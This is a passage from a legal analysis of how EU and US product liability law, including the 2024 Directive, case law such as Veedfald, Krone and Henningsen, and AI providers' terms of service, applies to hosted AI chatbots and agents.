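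The criteria work best when they agree, and the Institute does not explain how to weigh them when they conflict. AI agents could cause such conflicts. Someone who tells a hosted agent to sort out their home insurance has chosen and started the tool, but leaves most of the later decisions to the software. That person is a little like a taxi passenger who names a destination, but the passenger relies on a driver or an operator to supervise the journey, and normally nobody at the AI provider supervises the agent's work for a particular customer. The customer is therefore the more plausible user, though less obviously than with a chatbot.

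### Software that a company makes for its own use

Even if a court decides that a provider performed a service, the provider might be liable for the software behind it. The main authority for this is *Veedfald* (2001), in which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the 1985 Directive.

In November 1990, Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at Skejby hospital in Denmark. After removing the kidney, the staff flushed it with a fluid to prepare it for transplant. The fluid was defective. An artery became blocked, which made the kidney unusable. Another hospital's dispensary had made the fluid, and the same public authority owned and managed both hospitals.

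The authority argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, because Veedfald had not intended to buy any and the fluid had never left the "sphere of control" of the dispensary and the doctors. It also argued that the Directive did not cover the use of a product within a service. Finally, it said it had no economic purpose, since taxpayers funded both hospitals.

The judges rejected all three arguments. The case concerned a defective product that the hospital had used in a service, not a defect in the service itself. Making the fluid was still an economic activity despite the public funding, and the authority had admitted that a private hospital would be liable in similar circumstances. The fluid had stayed within the hospitals' control, but the judges did not consider this decisive, because the patient "must bring himself within that sphere of control" to receive it. They saw no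 reason for the answer to depend on whether the hospital had made the fluid or bought it. They ruled only on the meaning of the law and left Veedfald's claim for damages to the Danish court.

*Veedfald* is probably the closest any high court has come to considering the argument that a product never left its maker. A person who logs in to a hosted system also enters the maker's sphere of control, at least in a loose sense, because the system runs only on servers that the maker manages. The new Directive incorporates the result of *Veedfald* into its definitions of "putting into service" and "manufacturer", the second of which includes anyone who makes a product for their own use.

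The Institute suggests that the same reasoning might apply to the social media company in its illustration. The company would be liable as the manufacturer of its moderation software, even though moderating content is a service. A company that bought the software from someone else would not be liable as its manufacturer, although the supplier might be. On this view, a company that built its own self-driving cars and ran them as taxis would be in much the same position as the Danish authority.

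It is uncertain whether this reasoning extends to software. The fluid in *Veedfald* was a separate substance, which a chemist could have tested without observing the operation. A moderation algorithm is closely interwoven with the rest of the platform, and the Institute accepts that the Court might refuse to assess it separately. A broad reading of *Veedfald* would also leave very little of the exclusion for services, because most large digital services run on software that the company wrote or commissioned. The Institute suggests that it might matter whether the software directly exposed the victim to the risk. That would favour the depressed user over, for example, someone who suffers because the platform's accounting program failed.

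A claim might also be based on the app that people install to reach a hosted service. The app is clearly software, and the service behind it might be a related service, and so a component of the app. The Institute wonders whether this is too far-fetched, since the app may not really be what caused the harm. This approach would also make liability depend on a detail that has little to do with safety. Someone who used the service through an app could claim, but someone who used it in a browser might have no product to connect it to.

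### When the harm comes from information

Recital 13 also excludes information from product liability, including the content of digital files, such as e-books, and mere source code. Since a chatbot injures people mostly through what it tells them, a provider might argue that this exclusion covers its answers.

The provider's best precedent would be the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), which concerned inaccurate health advice in a newspaper. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* ran a column by a member of a religious order who was an expert in herbal medicine. He recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when he should have written minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused her severe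 pain.

She lost twice in the Austrian courts, and the country's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product. The judges held that it was not, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only the medium for it. The advice did not concern how the newspaper was presented or used, so it was not one of the newspaper's own characteristics. Strict product liability therefore did not apply to the publisher, the printer or the author, though the reader might still have a claim based on fault.

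The Institute applies the case to AI through three variations. In the first, a user posts a horseradish recipe with the wrong treatment time, and a platform's AI displays it unaltered. The platform is like the newspaper and should have the same protection. In the second, the AI writes the recipe itself from several sources and gets the time wrong. In the third, many people have posted the correct recipe, but faulty training makes the AI select only the version with the longest treatment time. The Institute would treat the last two as failures of the software, because what the AI did caused the injury.

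The Institute's reading is more persuasive, although a provider could object that the reader of a generated recipe is hurt in the same way as the reader in *Krone*, by believing bad advice and following it. A newspaper's paper and ink play no part in what the columnist recommends, but a chatbot's model produces the recommendation, so it seems artificial to call the model a mere medium for its own output. The Institute's reading is also more generous to claimants than the distinction in *Garcia* between an app's design and the ideas within it, since the generated words can themselves be evidence of the defect.

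Many real systems fall between the Institute's examples. A chatbot with a search function might copy a dangerous instruction word for word from a web page and surround it with accurate sentences of its own. The provider would say that it had only displayed someone else's information, and the injured person would reply that the chatbot had picked that page from thousands. The Institute's third version helps her only if she can show that something was wrong with the selection. She would also have to show that the answer caused her injury even though she chose to act on it, and the Directive leaves many questions of causation to national law.

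### Which harms the Directive covers

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Someone who suffers one of these harms can recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. Relatives may also be able to claim for their own losses if national law allows it, and an insurer that has compensated the injured person may be able to take over the claim.

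Personal injury includes damage to psychological health if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. A user who develops clinical depression might have a claim, but one who feels anxious or upset after talking to a chatbot would not. The Institute warns that this wording may narrow what counts as an injury under some national laws. It also considers lost opportunities in life to be outside the Directive, which could exclude some of the losses that American claimants attribute to social media.

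The old Directive allowed compensation for property damage only above €500. The new one has no such threshold, and it covers property used partly for work. It does not cover property used only for professional purposes, or the defective product itself.

The rule for data is narrower than the rule for physical property. If a hosted agent deletes a student's photographs, the student can claim the cost of recovering them. But the Directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. A freelancer who keeps client files and family photographs on the same laptop could therefore claim if a defective product destroyed the laptop, but not if an agent wiped the client files. If the owner has a backup, there may be no loss to compensate. A leak is not covered because the files still exist, though the victim may have a claim under data protection law.

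The Directive does not cover pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to a person or damage to property or data. This may be the most important exclusion for hosted AI, as many uses involve money rather than physical danger. In an example from ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not for money the agent loses. Someone kept off work by bad medical advice can thus be compensated for lost wages, but someone who loses the same amount by following bad investment advice cannot.

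Privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the Directive. If a biased credit-scoring system turns down a bank customer, the customer would need another legal basis for a claim, even though the system is software and may be seriously flawed. The Directive does not affect contract and negligence claims under national law, but those laws differ between member states. The European Commission proposed common rules on evidence for fault-based claims about AI but withdrew them in 2025.

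### Which countries have passed their laws

A directive tells member states what their laws must achieve, and each state then has to pass or amend its own legislation. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many governments seem likely to miss it. In Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which dates from late summer, the law firm counted three states that had finished:

- Hungary, whose parliament adopted its law on 16 December 2025
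- Lithuania, on 25 June 2026
- Croatia, on 7 July 2026.

Twelve more countries had drafts. Another seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but had not published a draft. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since joined the first group. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, gave 8 October as the date of the parliamentary vote on the new product liability law. A press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that week that the law had passed. According to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the law will apply to apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

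At least four states have passed their laws. Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills before their parliaments in the summer and may have passed them since. Austria is running late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on 12 November and that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

The national laws should be nearly identical, because states may not adopt stricter or milder rules except where the Directive allows it. States can decide whether to compensate for pain and suffering. They also have some freedom over the development-risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated August 2026), Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses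 and colleagues list Germany, Hungary and Croatia among the states keeping the defence, and note that Finland's draft leaves it out. The defence could help an AI provider whose model failed in a way that no known test would have revealed.

The 1985 Directive will still govern products that reached the market before the new rules apply. For a chatbot that launched in 2023 and has changed many times since, a court may have to decide whether the current version is a new product.

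The Court of Justice may not rule for years on where software ends and a service begins, because a national court must first refer a question. Its ruling in *Krone* came more than four years after the newspaper column, and its ruling in *Veedfald* came more than ten years after the failed transplant. Until the Court rules, national judges may adopt or ignore the Institute's tentative criteria.

Claimants in countries that miss the deadline generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in the light of a directive's wording and purpose, as the judges repeated in *Veedfald*, but there are limits to how far they can reinterpret an old statute. So for a while, a person injured by a hosted chatbot in Vienna may have a weaker claim than someone with the same injury in Budapest.

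## When is a system that its provider keeps changing judged defective?

A court usually judges a purchased product as it was when it left the maker. A hosted AI system stays with its provider, so a court needs some other date. Under EU law, the date is when the manufacturer's control ends, so a court would probably judge the version of a hosted system that was running when the injury happened. American courts don't appear to have settled how their rule for goods applies to a system that its provider keeps changing.

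Suppose a company launches a hosted symptom checker in January 2027 that tells anyone who reports a sudden, severe headache to go to hospital. In March the company redesigns the page. In June it installs a new model to reduce false alarms, but the new model is too reassuring. In July a man reports such a headache, and the checker tells him to rest. He has bleeding in his brain, and the delay in treatment leaves him disabled. His sister had bought a copy of the January version for her laptop and never changed it, so it would still have told him to go to hospital.

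### The American rule for goods

Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third), a court asks whether a product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". Courts therefore generally judge a product by the standards of that time, so a car sold in 1960 is not defective today merely because it has no airbags.

After the sale, the maker has only limited duties. The Restatement requires a warning about a newly discovered danger if a reasonable seller would give one, which depends on four conditions:

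- the seller knows, or ought to know, that the product poses a substantial risk
- it can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know about the risk
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning
- the risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

The duty to recall a product is narrower, arising only if a government order specifically requires a recall or the company starts one voluntarily. Even then, the company is liable only if it acts carelessly in the recall. State courts differ on how much of this they accept. A claimant who relies on either duty is bringing a negligence claim.

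A provider of hosted AI can easily meet the conditions for a warning, because it can put a notice on every user's screen. The limits on recalls are less suited to hosted AI. Tracing and repairing thousands of cars is expensive, but the symptom checker's provider could restore the January version for everyone at once, if it had kept a copy.

### Launch, update or session?

To apply the American rule to a hosted system, a court would have to decide when the "sale or distribution" took place. If it chose the January launch, the man's strict liability claim would fail, because the checker gave sound advice in January. He could still argue that the company was careless in June. The launch date is easy to establish, but using it would protect the provider from strict liability for its own later changes, whereas the rule for goods exists partly to protect makers from changes that other people make.

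A court could instead treat each update as a new distribution and judge the June version by what was known in June, as it would with a car maker's yearly models. Deciding what counts as an update is difficult, because a provider may change the model, the standing instructions it gives the model, the safety filters or the sources the system searches, sometimes for only some users.

A third possibility is that the company supplies the checker again in each session. The rental cases partly support this, because the warranty in *Cintrone* lasted for the whole rental.

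Whether a court judges the checker as of its last update or as of the user's session matters most when medical knowledge changes but the provider leaves the checker as it was. Suppose researchers discover in late June that a common painkiller is dangerous for people with a certain heart condition, and the checker recommends it to such a person a few days later. If the court uses the date of the last update, the checker met the standards of that time, and the injured person has to argue that the company was too slow to warn users or correct the advice. If the court uses the date of the session, the company supplied an unsafe product and may be strictly liable, even if no careful company could have reacted so quickly.

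Dating the product by its latest update seems to fit the existing American rule best. This makes the provider responsible for every change it chooses to make, and negligence law can cover delays between changes.

### The end of control in EU law

Under Article 7(2) of the European Union's 2024 Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider, among other circumstances, when the manufacturer placed it on the market or put it into service. If the manufacturer kept control of the product after that, the relevant moment is when the product left the manufacturer's control. A provider of hosted AI keeps control for as long as it can update the service.

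In its bill to implement the Directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government reasons that manufacturers who keep control of a product can still prevent defects after production ends. In a written opinion for the German parliament, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), Schmidt-Kessel calls the new timing rules the central change in the law. He quotes another scholar's summary, "liability follows control", and describes the rules as replacing the "factory gate principle" with manufacturer's control.

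The Directive lists the end of control as one circumstance among several, while the German bill covers it in a separate section and requires the court to judge the product as of that date. Neither text fits a hosted system perfectly, because the company still controlled the checker when the man was injured, and a court can hardly wait for that control to end. The sensible reading is that the court should judge the checker as it was in July, though the Directive does not say this explicitly.

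Under Article 7(3), an improvement does not count as an admission that the previous version was unsafe. If the company corrects the headache advice in August, the correction alone doesn't make the June version defective. A court may consider that a company withdrew a version for safety reasons, but the withdrawal does not create a presumption of a defect.

### Defects that appear after launch

Article 11(1)(c) keeps the traditional defence for defects that arise later. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to any of the following and the cause was within the manufacturer's control:

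- a related service
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety
- a substantial modification of the product.

A hosted AI system consists largely of software that its provider controls, so the defence covers very little. The provider cannot avoid liability for the June model by proving that the January model was sound.

The exception for missing updates matters when a provider leaves a system unchanged. The Directive's recitals discuss it mainly in connection with cybersecurity, but the article refers to safety in general, which could cover updates that correct dangerous medical advice. The recitals also state that the Directive imposes no obligation to provide updates, though in practice its effect may be similar. Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* describes the German draft as creating an indirect obligation, because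 a manufacturer that could have fixed a defect with an update may remain liable if it doesn't. The law firm considers it unclear how long this obligation lasts.

Some systems change without an update because they continue to learn in use. Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider how this ability affects the product, and under a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The European Law Institute concludes that a dangerous capacity to learn could itself be the defect. The defect would then have existed from the start, so the manufacturer could not argue that it arose later.

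The exceptions in Article 11(2) refer only to the defence for later defects, so the development-risk defence remains available in countries that keep it, although Product Law Perspective, a law-firm blog, applies the exceptions to both. Continuing control still makes the development-risk defence harder to use, because the recitals refer to the state of knowledge during the whole period of control, and to the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the company itself knew. On that reading, a company could not excuse advice given in July by pointing out that nobody knew of the danger in January.

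### The hosted checker and the unchanged copy

The table compares the possible dates for the man's claim, assuming that the court accepts the checker as a product.

| Approach | When the court judges the checker | Effect on the man's claim |
|---|---|---|
| US rule, dated from launch | January | Strict liability fails; negligence is still possible |
| US rule, dated from the latest update | June | Strict liability claim can proceed against the June version |
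| US rule, dated from each session | July | Strict liability claim can proceed, and could also cover dangers discovered since June |
| 2024 Directive | Probably July | Claim can proceed, and the company cannot rely on the sound January version |

If the January version had already contained the fault, the choice of date would matter much less, because the checker would have been unsafe on all of these dates.

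The sister's copy does not have the June fault, but it also will not receive information about new dangers. If it recommends the painkiller to her in July, after the late-June discovery, a court applying the American rule would judge the copy by the standards of January, and she would probably have to rely on the duty to warn.

Under the Directive, the company's liability depends largely on whether it can send updates to her laptop. If it can, it still controls the copy and may be liable for failing to correct the advice. If it sent a correction that she didn't install, the recitals suggest that it should not be liable for the missing update, and a court could also reduce her compensation if she was careless. Users of the hosted checker cannot miss a correction in this way, because the provider installs every update itself. If the company cannot update the copy, its control ended in January,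 and it could argue that nobody could have discovered the danger at that time.

This gives companies some reason to sell copies that they cannot update. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act limits this option by requiring manufacturers to provide security updates, although those updates need not improve a product's medical advice.

### Time limits

Under Article 16 of the European Union Directive, an injured person has three years to start a claim. The period begins when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. The man knows in July that he is ill, but he may not learn until much later that the June model was at fault.

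A final limit also applies, regardless of what the injured person knows. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge, unless the person has already started proceedings. Some American states have similar cut-off dates, often running from the first sale.

In the EU, the ten-year period starts again only after a *substantial modification*. If EU or national safety law sets a threshold for the product, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Software updates and an AI system's continuous learning can both qualify.

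The March redesign almost certainly does not count as a substantial change. The June model increased the risk, but the company could argue that the product's purpose was the same and that it had foreseen changes of model in its risk assessment. If a court agreed, the ten years would still run from January 2027. Someone injured in 2038 by a fault that the company introduced that year could then be too late to claim if no earlier change had been substantial. That result would be hard to defend, because the limit is meant to protect manufacturers from claims about ageing products. A court might avoid it by treating a new model as a new product, or by considering many small updates together.

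### Services launched before 9 December 2026

The same test helps determine whether an older service still falls under the 1985 Directive. If a provider launched a chatbot in 2023 and substantially modifies it in 2027, the new Directive treats the modified chatbot as a new product, so its rules should apply.

It is harder to tell whether smaller updates bring an older product under the new rules. Product Law Perspective says that a later "substantial modification or update" can do so. The Directive gives less support for including every update, because its recitals say that updates short of a substantial modification do not affect the original product's ten-year period. On a strict reading, a chatbot from 2023 could remain under the old law through years of minor changes. The old law also has a defence for defects that arise later, without the new law's exceptions for software and updates.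 The provider of an old service could therefore have a better defence for a faulty update than a competitor that launched in 2027.

A claimant could reply that the update is itself software, and therefore a product that the company first supplied after the starting date. This argument is untested, but it has some force when the update replaces the entire model. A provider that advertises a new model under a new name could have difficulty convincing a court that it was still supplying the product from 2023.

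The claimant would also need evidence of what had changed and what the provider's first risk assessment had foreseen. The provider holds that evidence, and the claimant may not be able to obtain it under the new Directive's disclosure rules until the court is satisfied that the new law applies. National disclosure rules could give the claimant access before then.

### Proving what the June version did

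An expert can examine the sister's laptop years later and ask the January version the same question a hundred times. By the time the man finds a lawyer, the company may have replaced the June model, and testing the current version would reveal little about the old one. Even the June model might not give the same answer twice, so the company's log of his conversation could be important.

Article 9 of the European Union Directive addresses part of this problem by requiring the defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. The man could ask for his conversation log, the record of changes in June and the results of tests on the new model. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable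 form. The company can ask for evidence too, such as the man's medical records, if it shows that it needs them for its defence.

Countries are implementing these rules differently. Under the recitals, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. According to a June 2026 update from the law firm Covington (2025), Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order this. Finland's draft limits such orders to how existing evidence is presented, and rules out enforcement by fines or bailiffs. Logs may therefore be harder to obtain in Finland than in Denmark.

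If the company fails to disclose evidence as required, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the recitals, this includes a product that lacks a logging function required by law.

A product is also presumed defective when an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use causes the damage. The recitals' example is an exploding glass bottle. The European Law Institute points out that applying this presumption requires some idea of what the product should never do. Telling someone with classic signs of a brain haemorrhage to rest might count as an obvious malfunction, but a mistake about an ambiguous rash probably would not.

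The most useful presumption for claims about AI may be the one for technically complex cases. If the man still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, he only needs to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of his injury. He does not have to explain how the model works, or prove how difficult that is. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, so they are less drastic than reversing the burden of proof.

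Claimants could also benefit from many people using the same version. Under the recitals, a court should be able to find a product defective without separate proof if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The rule seems to have been written for physical goods such as medical devices, but users of the same June model have a good argument that it should cover them. They might still have to show that the provider had given them all the same settings.

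Deleted evidence is a harder problem because Article 9 covers only what is at the defendant's disposal, and the Directive contains no general duty to keep old models or logs. A company that routinely deletes them could say it has nothing to disclose. The man could then rely on the presumption for complex cases, but he would still need enough evidence to show a defect was likely. Complaints from other people who used the checker that summer might be his best evidence.

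## Can terms of service shift the loss to the user?

Terms of service can leave a user bearing most of a financial loss and determine where the user has to bring a claim. They protect the provider much less against claims for bodily injury. American courts generally don't enforce contract terms that exclude a seller's liability for injuries caused by a defective product, and EU law bans such terms. Terms of service also don't bind anyone who never accepted them.

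In the United States, these limits protect users of products better than users of services. Whether a court treats hosted AI as a product or a service therefore affects how much of the loss the terms can shift to the user.

### What users agree to

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, have separate terms for individuals and businesses. For individuals, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) on 8 October 2025. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, add rules for particular features. OpenAI's business customers accept the OpenAI Services Agreement, and the table shows a version from May 2025.

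| Clause | OpenAI, individuals | Anthropic, individuals | OpenAI, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of quality | None ("as is") | None ("as is" and "as available") | The service will broadly match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' payments for the service concerned or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' payments, for both sides, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
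| Indemnity for claims by others | Business users cover OpenAI | Every user covers Anthropic | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims about its content, its applications and its misuse of the service |
| Disputes | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days; no class actions | State or federal courts in San Francisco | Arbitration |
| Checking output | User must evaluate it before using or sharing it | User should confirm it independently | Customer alone is responsible for evaluating it |
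| Age | 13 or over, with a parent's permission under 18 | 18 or over | Minors need a parent's or guardian's consent |

Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. A free user could recover at most $100 from either. Both companies also exclude whole categories of loss, such as lost profits.

Anthropic's liability cap covers claims "in contract, tort (including negligence) or otherwise", a tort being a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract. OpenAI's cap covers its liability "under these terms". An injured user could argue that OpenAI's cap doesn't cover a negligence claim, because the claim arises under the general law rather than the terms. Courts usually interpret an unclear standard contract against the company that wrote it, so the argument might succeed.

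The indemnity clause matters when someone other than the user is harmed. Suppose a man asks Claude to tidy a shared drive, and it deletes his sister's photographs. If she sues Anthropic, the terms would require him to pay Anthropic's legal costs and any compensation it owes her. Anthropic also makes him responsible for all "Actions", meaning whatever Claude does on his behalf. OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations for an indemnity, but it makes users responsible for what its agents do, including their purchases. It also requires users to give the agents clear instructions and suitable limits, and to review what the agents do.

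Providers make some promises in return, mostly about copyright. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, by the end of 2023 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other companies were offering to protect customers, though generally not users of free versions, against intellectual property claims over AI output. OpenAI's promise to business customers about output covers only intellectual property, so it may protect a company against an illustrator's claim over an AI-generated picture it published, but not against a claim from a customer who followed dangerous AI-generated instructions.

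Usage rules can also shift responsibility. Anthropic forbids users to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities. OpenAI forbids them to use output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as whether to offer a job or a loan. It also says it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI also forbids using its services for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, thought OpenAI meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. OpenAI told the outlet that it had not changed how its model behaves.

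That reply weakens the rule as a defence. In product cases, courts generally consider how people will foreseeably use a product, and a company that lets its chatbot answer medical questions can foresee that people will ask them, even if its terms forbid it.

### What sellers of goods had already tried

Car makers used similar clauses in the 1950s, and *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960) is the best-known American decision against such clauses. Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed while she was driving, and the car veered into a wall and injured her. In fine print on the back of the purchase order, Chrysler, the manufacturer, promised only to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles and excluded all other warranties. Under these terms, Chrysler would have replaced the defective steering part but paid nothing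 for Helen's injuries.

The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce the exclusion, calling it "so inimical to the public good" that it was invalid. The industry's trade association had written the warranty and the large American manufacturers all used it, so a buyer could not get a better one at another showroom. Few buyers would have understood from the fine print that they were giving up a claim for personal injury. The court also let Helen Henningsen rely on the implied warranty even though her husband had signed the contract.

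The comparison with hosted AI is fairly close. An individual cannot negotiate with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a free user who moves from one to the other finds the same $100 cap. Anthropic also says it would not offer its services on these terms without the limits. But many people pay nothing for a chatbot, and someone who dislikes the terms can download an open-weight model, although its licence may contain a similar disclaimer. Both companies also print their disclaimers in capital letters, which Anthropic says is to make sure users see them. The *Henningsen* court, however, objected to the buyer's lack of alternatives as well as the small print, and larger type would not have fixed that.

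Legislatures have also restricted warranty disclaimers for goods, and Fortnow and Kim describe several of these rules in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a disclaimer of implied warranties must be conspicuous, and a seller may not disclaim an express warranty, which an advertisement can create. The federal Magnuson–Moss Warranty Act restricts disclaimers further. In California, a seller of consumer goods "as is" must attach a notice telling the buyer in simple language that the entire risk of poor quality is theirs and that they must pay for all repairs.

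Under the Code, a clause limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is also presumed to be unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. This presumption does not apply to clauses limiting damages for commercial loss.

Some AI providers' terms go beyond an ordinary sale by requiring users to pay the provider's legal costs if the service harms someone else, and by letting the provider alter the service while customers are using it. The buyer of a kettle doesn't normally agree to either. Anthropic may modify or discontinue its service without notice and accepts no liability for doing so. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that seriously disadvantage users, but anyone who objects must stop using the service.

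The duty to check is also unusual. A car maker might tell drivers to have their brakes serviced, but it doesn't make them responsible for testing the brakes before every journey. Users of ChatGPT must evaluate each answer, though many ask because they don't know the answer. A pharmacist can check what a chatbot tells her about a drug dose, but her customer probably can't without asking her, and then he wouldn't need the chatbot. An AI agent may cause harm before the user has anything to check.

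Both companies keep ownership of their systems but assign to the user whatever rights they have in the output. A buyer's ownership has never excused a manufacturer for a defect that was present at handover, and a dangerously wrong answer is likewise already wrong when the model produces it. This counts against the argument a provider might make that the user, as owner of the answer, is now responsible for it.

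### Whom the terms bind

A contract needs agreement, and on a website that usually means a click. OpenAI and Anthropic also treat use of the service as acceptance. American courts ask whether the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and whether the user did something that clearly showed assent. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to hold people to an arbitration clause because the link to it was further down the page than the download button, and people downloaded the software without seeing that any terms existed. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a notice in tiny grey type above a "continue" button.

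Neither court required people to have read the terms. A visible link and a button marked "I agree" will usually be enough, even though hardly anyone follows the link. Providers can easily meet this standard when someone opens an account. They may find it harder to prove agreement if the person used a chatbot without an account or through another company's website.

Changes to the terms raise the same problem. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a telephone customer was not bound by new terms that the company had merely posted on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes. Anthropic's consumer terms allow the company to change them by posting a new version, and continued use then counts as agreement. A court following *Douglas* might not enforce a change that the user had no notice of. OpenAI promises to notify users by email or in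 the product, which is safer for the company and fairer to the user, but the promise covers only changes that seriously disadvantage users.

Children can cancel most contracts they make. In California, someone who makes a contract while under 18 can usually cancel it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and if they die in that period, their heirs can cancel it. This matters because several of the best-known lawsuits over chatbots concern teenagers. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and it also relied on the clause under which users accept output at their own risk.

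If Adam Raine, who was 16, had no permission to use ChatGPT, it is hard to see why the rest of the terms should bind him. OpenAI could still cite the age rule as evidence that he used the service in a forbidden way. The Raines might reply that a company that does little to check ages can expect children to ignore the rule.

The firmest limit is that a contract between two people cannot take away a third person's right to sue. A passer-by injured by a deployer's AI agent has not agreed to any liability cap, arbitration clause or duty to check the output. In many states, the relatives of someone who has died are partly in the same position, because the wrongful death claim belongs to them.

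A contract can give rights to outsiders, however, and providers use this. OpenAI's terms extend its limits on liability to its affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors. A company that supplies OpenAI with computing power could therefore rely on those limits against a ChatGPT user, but neither company could rely on them against someone the user hurts.

An indemnity clause doesn't stop the injured person from recovering the full amount from the provider, which then tries to recover the money from the user. Most individuals could not pay a large award, so a consumer indemnity probably works better as a deterrent than as a source of money.

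### Injuries from products

Section 18 of the Restatement (Third) states the general American rule for products. Disclaimers, limits on remedies and waivers by buyers "do not bar or reduce otherwise valid products-liability claims" against commercial sellers and distributors of new products for harm to persons. The section applies to sellers "or other distributors", so a provider could not avoid this rule by arguing that it never sold the system. An official comment leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could accept less protection in return for some benefit, but someone clicking through a sign-up page has no such power.

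Suppose a court decides that a hosted symptom checker is a product, and that a defect in it delayed a man's treatment and left him disabled. Under section 18, neither the $100 cap nor the words "as is" would reduce his strict liability claim. The terms might still matter to other questions, such as whether he behaved reasonably.

*Price v. Shell* concerned an indemnity clause. Shell had leased the fuel truck to Flying Tiger under a printed lease in which the airline agreed to cover "any and all claims and liability for injury or death" connected with the equipment. After the ladder broke and injured Merton Price, Shell asked the airline to reimburse it. Shell argued that the clause plainly covered the accident. It also argued that strict liability amounted to no more than passive negligence, such as failing to notice a danger, which a general clause can cover.

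The California Supreme Court ruled against Shell. Under the court's earlier decisions, a company that wanted protection from its own active negligence had to say so "expressly and unequivocally", so that the other side knew what it was taking on. Shell's clause didn't mention negligence by Shell, let alone strict liability. The court added that it would "do violence to the doctrine" to read such a general clause as shifting liability from the supplier of a defective article to the user whom strict liability was meant to protect.

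California law governs Anthropic's consumer terms. Their indemnity clause covers liabilities "arising out of or related to" the user's access to or use of the service, but it doesn't mention Anthropic's own negligence or strict liability. The paragraphs limiting Anthropic's liability to the user mention both, which shows that the company knew how to include them. If a court treated Claude as a product, a user would have a good argument that *Price* prevents Anthropic from passing on strict liability for a defect.

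The judges were interpreting a general clause and didn't decide whether a clear one would work. A provider could therefore rewrite its indemnity to name strict liability. A court might still refuse to enforce that clause against a consumer, either because it defeats the purpose of strict liability or because it is unconscionable. The clause would have a better chance against a large company with its own lawyers.

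### The European rules

Under Article 15 of the EU's 2024 Directive, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a company's liability under the Directive to the injured person. A $100 liability cap in the terms of service therefore has no effect on claims under the Directive.

Article 15 protects the injured person but doesn't stop businesses from dividing the cost among themselves. It also doesn't clearly prevent a provider from seeking an indemnity from a consumer after someone else has been hurt. It doesn't cover losses outside the Directive, such as purely financial ones.

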